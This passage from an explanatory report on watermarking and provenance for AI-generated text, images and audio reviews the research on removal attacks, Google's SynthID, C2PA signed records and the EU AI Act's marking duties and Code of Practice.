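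Sadasivan and colleagues objected that the reply depends on independent samples, whereas sentences in one document are related, and a teacher can't ask a student for dozens of essays to check one. This is a good objection to detectors that judge by style. It has less force against a watermark, because pseudorandom scores in different contexts behave almost as if they were independent, and one long text provides hundreds of them. But more text won't help if paraphrasing has removed every trace of the key, because the scores of AI and human text then have the same distribution.

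### The argument against strong watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly making the content worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as replacing up to a certain number of words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker has two things:

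- **A way to judge quality.** The attacker can tell how good a response to a prompt is, at least up to the standard of the marked model.
- **A way to make small changes.** Each random change has a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and a series of them can reach the whole range of good responses in a reasonable time.

The proof assumes that the detector rarely flags an unmarked response, so only a small fraction of the good responses to a prompt can count as marked. An attacker starts with a marked response and makes random changes, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the result hardly depends on the starting response, so it is unlikely to be in the marked fraction. The argument doesn't depend on how the mark works or on the attacker knowing the key, so it also applies to schemes not yet invented.

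The assumption about quality is fairly realistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that the marked model can be used to judge quality, since checking a response is usually easier than writing one, and that this will work better as models improve. The assumption is more plausible for a school essay than for a long technical report whose errors only a specialist would notice.

The assumption about small changes is stronger. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which revisits the theorem, formally restates this assumption as a requirement that, at every level of quality, the changes can lead from any response at or above that level to any other without dropping below it, and do not fall into a fixed cycle. It is doubtful that real text behaves this way. Two good essays may defend opposite conclusions, and an essay halfway between them would contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking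 itself needs many good responses, because a prompt with only one right answer leaves no room for a watermark. This reply doesn't address prompts with several good answers that are far apart.

A watermark may still be removable if this assumption fails. The theorem requires that the changes can reach every good response, but an attacker only needs to reach one without the mark. In experiments with news text from Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average z-scores for three watermarks from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below 1.645, the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the altered texts slightly worse than the originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores exclude texts from failed removal attempts.

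The theorem also guarantees only that the attacker's result will answer the prompt as well as the original did, not that it will keep the same meaning, as a paraphrase would. That may be enough for a student who would accept any essay that gets the same grade, but not for someone who wants to publish one particular text without its watermark.

### Undetectable watermarks

Cryptographers have proved that watermarks can meet some very demanding requirements. When a distortion-free scheme uses a fixed key, its repeated answers become more alike, which an observer might notice. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) presents a scheme that avoids this problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even after seeing many answers.

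*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) shows how to make watermarks that are undetectable without the key also tolerate errors. The redundancy in an ordinary error-correcting code leaves a visible pattern, but the output of a pseudorandom code looks random to anyone without the key. A language model can therefore use this output in place of ordinary random numbers when it samples text. Someone with the key can still recognise the code's output after a limited share of it has changed.

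These results are compatible with the bound on AUROC because a watermark's operator keeps the key that produces the seeds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had argued that a model driven by pseudorandom numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so its output is very far from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no efficient detector can use that distance without knowing the seed. Both can be right, since the operator can use the key to easily tell apart two kinds of text that look alike to an outsider.

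The theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't conflict with these results either. It concerns an attacker who changes the text, which doesn't require detecting the watermark. A scheme based on pseudorandom codes withstands only a limited amount of change, so it is a weak watermark in their sense, however well hidden it is.

### Models that carry no mark

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, run the sampler on their own computer and leave out the watermark. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the commentator Goedecke (2026) argues that even if the law made every provider watermark its output, a small local model could remove the mark by rewording the text. In the 2023 tests, a little over half of the 300-token texts were still detectable after one rewording by a small chat model, so "trivial" overstates those results. But today's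 small models write much better and probably reword more thoroughly.

Given these difficulties, Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* suggests that watermarking should aim to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content remains identifiable. It predicts that watermarking will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

Some researchers instead try to put the mark into an open model's parameters, so that it stays with the model no matter who runs the sampler. Phan and colleagues report that training the model further or merging it with another can weaken these marks. Detecting them may also require evidence from many outputs, which makes them better suited to showing that someone copied a model than to checking a single essay.

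## Marks on images and sound, signed file records and the EU rules

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about three million colour values, and a program can shift most of them slightly without anyone seeing the difference. That leaves far more room for a hidden mark than a page of text, where every change means a different word. The picture's file can also hold a signed record of its origin. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark images, audio, video and text, although the available techniques work much better for some than for others.

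### Training an image watermark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google puts on all its AI-generated images. By October 2025, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. SynthID-Image changes a picture after the model has finished it, whereas Google's text watermark works while the model is choosing words.

One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels. Another, the decoder, judges whether a picture has the mark. Nobody designs the pattern by hand. The two networks develop it together over many rounds of training:

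1. The encoder marks a training image.
2. A program alters both the marked copy and the unmarked original, for example by cropping, resizing or compressing them.
3. The decoder judges whether each one has the mark.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while keeping the marked copy close to the original.

In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and the decoder g that make the average of

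ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

as small as possible, provided that d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here x is an image, τ is a random alteration and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, with +1 standing for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked". The function d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference that the designers allow. Altering the unmarked images too keeps the decoder from mistaking the traces of compression for the watermark.

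A larger ε lets the mark survive harsher alterations but makes it easier to see. A longer message also makes the problem harder. Some pictures, such as logos in a few flat colours, pixel art and sparse drawings, have little detail to hide a mark in. Gowal and colleagues gave these special attention because standard collections of test photographs rarely include them.

SynthID-Image marks the finished picture, so Google can use one detector for every image model it has now or builds later. A watermark built into the generation process would need a new detector for each model, or one trained to recognise them all. But SynthID-Image always changes the picture a little, whereas some built-in methods provably don't reduce quality, though they can make a model's pictures less varied.

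To check that the mark was invisible, the development team compared originals and marked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked ones. They aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of guessing. Outside raters saw only one version of each picture and looked for flaws. If there was no statistically significant difference in how often they found flaws in marked and original pictures, the team concluded that the mark was invisible. The side-by-side test is more convincing because a small study of separate pictures can easily miss a real difference.

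Gowal and colleagues set the decoder's threshold by running it on large sets of images, and used the same threshold for every kind of alteration. They say earlier papers overlooked this and so overstated how robust their watermarks were. In their comparison, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners beat other watermarks for finished images on both quality and robustness. Google was testing its own product, and the test covered ordinary alterations such as compression and photo filters.

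Someone trying to remove a watermark will look for the alterations it handles worst. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) reduced the best detection rate to 43% in an independent test of image watermarks from the research literature. SynthID may do better or worse than those schemes, but the result shows that a watermark that survives compression may not survive a deliberate attack.

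An audio watermark encoder makes inaudible changes to the recording. It can add the watermark while the model is still generating the rest of the audio, but a very short clip may not contain enough of the signal to detect.

### Signed records in files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for attaching a signed record to a media file. Camera makers and news organisations also use it, so a record doesn't necessarily mean that AI was involved. Users see these records under the name Content Credentials. For an image from ChatGPT, the process goes like this:

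1. OpenAI's software writes statements about the image, such as which tool created it and when. If someone later edits the image in a program that supports C2PA, that program adds a new record that lists the edits and refers to the earlier one.
2. The software computes a hash of the image file, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The software puts the hash in the record, which ties the statements to this particular file.
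3. OpenAI signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate, which links the matching public key to OpenAI.
4. A program that checks the file recomputes the hash, uses the public key to test the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

If everything matches, the file hasn't changed since it was signed. The signature doesn't prove that the statements are true or complete. If someone points a C2PA camera at a printed AI picture, the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to image files that Claude generates or processes, so a valid record may mean only that somebody asked Claude to convert a file.

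A screenshot loses the record because it copies only the pixels on the screen into a new file. Reattaching the old record wouldn't work because its hash wouldn't match the new file. Uploading a picture to a website or changing its format can also strip the record. A watermark is part of the pixels, so the screenshot copies it too, and the decoder was trained on resized and compressed pictures.

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024 and added Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). After a screenshot, the watermark may still show that the picture came from OpenAI, but it can't supply the details that were in the record. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, since the picture may have lost both.

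### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The mark can be invisible to people. Article 50(4) requires those who use such systems to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose that text is AI-written if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

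The provider's marking technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". According to the European Commission's summary of the article, this requirement takes into account the limitations of each type of content, the costs and the state of the art.

The article has two exceptions. One is for systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, which would probably include a spell checker. The other is for systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, also reports an exception for "very short text", where a statistical watermark would be too weak to detect.

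The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray says an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The Commission adopted its guidelines on the article on 20 July, according to Cobalt, another law firm, so providers of new systems had less than two weeks to study them before the duty applied.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. National authorities have only recently begun to organise enforcement. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), says that Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies,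 order them to stop using a system and impose fines.

By the end of the grace period, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all marking at least some of their models' text. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which output from ChatGPT and Codex was eligible when it announced its watermark. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of ChatGPT's text in the EU carried the watermark on 2 December. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have to work out what the law requires of them and turn the watermark on if necessary.

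### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU rules. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign are still bound by the law. The Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. The Code has two sections, one on marking and detection by providers and one on visible labels.

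The Code calls for layered marking, which means combining techniques that fail in different circumstances. OpenAI's images, which carry both a signed record and a watermark, are the clearest example. Other types of content may have only one layer. For audio, OpenAI lists only a watermark. Text copied out of a chat has no file to hold a signed record, so it depends entirely on the watermark in its wording.

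Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks. Anthropic cites this commitment in opening its text detector to certain outside groups, including law enforcement, fact-checkers and educational organisations.

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one section by 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The list doesn't include xAI, which develops Grok, or the image generator Midjourney.

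Earlier commitments in the United States were more limited than the EU rules. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other provenance systems for AI-generated audio and images, but not for text. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it also leaves out text.

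### The four tests applied to text

In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) published a study of techniques for marking text. It defines each of the four tests and adds a fifth, accessibility, which concerns how easily people can check a mark and understand the result. The study calls existing techniques promising. The measurements published so far suggest that none of them fully meets the four tests:

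| Test | The study's definition | Results for text watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | How well the technique tells AI text from human text | textGrain: about 80% of unedited 200-token passages found |
| Robust | How mature the technique is and how well it withstands editing | textGrain: 17% found after 25% of the words changed |
| Reliable | How consistent it is across kinds of text, and how hard the mark is to forge | SynthID-Text: close to chance on code |
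| Interoperable | Whether one detection method could work for every provider | No shared interface |

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on solutions to programming problems written by two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The detector's AUROC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The marked and unmarked answers were generated from the same random starting point, and in at least a quarter of cases the two programs were identical, character for character, so no detector could tell them apart. Most of the programs were also short.

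For prose, Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, while Sander and colleagues, using the same scheme, detected 89% at the stricter rate of 0.1%. The two teams used different models, and differences in sampling settings may also have contributed to the gap. A detection rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

Images come closer to meeting the tests. Any program that supports C2PA can read any company's record, and the watermark provides some protection when the record is lost. But interoperability is incomplete. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID on images, but OpenAI's public tool reports only its own marks.

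A provider can probably still comply using a weak text watermark. The article sets no minimum detection rate, and "as far as technically feasible" allows for the lack of a better method. It is hard to decide when a provider has fallen short, because regulators have no agreed test for distinguishing a poor watermark from the best one available.

### Who can check a mark

Anyone with the right software can check a C2PA record, because its certificate contains the public key. Detecting most watermarks requires a secret key or a trained decoder, so the company that holds it decides who can check for the watermark.

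Public access to detection tools for images and audio is fairly open. OpenAI has a public page that checks both for its own marks, and Anthropic offers a free tool for the records that Claude attaches to files. Google at first limited its image detector to trusted testers, but since November 2025 anyone has been able to check an image for Google's watermark in the Gemini app.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their text detectors. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and that a newsroom could qualify. The detector shows only whether it finds OpenAI's watermark, not anything about the user or the conversation. OpenAI gave the risk of false positives and missed watermarks as a reason for the restriction. This concern is reasonable because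 a teacher with access might treat a false positive as proof of cheating.

Security is another reason to limit access to the detector. Gowal and colleagues point out that the threats to an image watermark depend on how much outsiders can learn about it, and they suggest limiting how often anyone can query the detector. Some text watermarks avoid part of this problem because anyone can check them with a public key that can't be used to forge them.

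Nemecek and colleagues argue that restricted access leaves the public unable to check what companies say about their watermarks. Outsiders can test some claims, such as Anthropic's statement that it adds no hidden characters to Claude's text. People who have inspected the text found none. Outsiders need the company's help to test other claims. In the tests on open models, SynthID-Text made no measurable difference to prose and had a small effect on code. The share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with Llama and didn't measurably change with Gemma. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison on Claude, because users can't turn its watermark off.

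Claims about privacy are harder still to check. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user. But a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could trace a text by finding the key that matched, and no outside test of the output would reveal this. Only an audit of how the company manages its keys could show whether it does this, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

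Nemecek and colleagues therefore make five demands:

- Companies should release matching outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no.
- They should disclose their settings, including whether they turn the watermark off in predictable text.
- Independent auditors should examine how companies manage keys and detectors.
- Everyone should use the same protocol to evaluate watermarks.
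- Providers should agree on a common way to submit a text to all their detectors.

The case for disclosing settings is especially strong. A company has a reason to turn the watermark off in code, where it is hard to detect and might cause errors, but the law makes no general exception for code. Without disclosure, a regulator might not know that a large share of the output had no mark. Disclosing the settings wouldn't reveal the key.

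A detector that gives scores is riskier. Researchers could use it to measure how much editing a watermark withstands, but someone trying to remove the mark could use it to check their progress. Nemecek and colleagues also mention the option of giving scores only to accredited researchers, which would allow independent tests without opening the detector to everyone.
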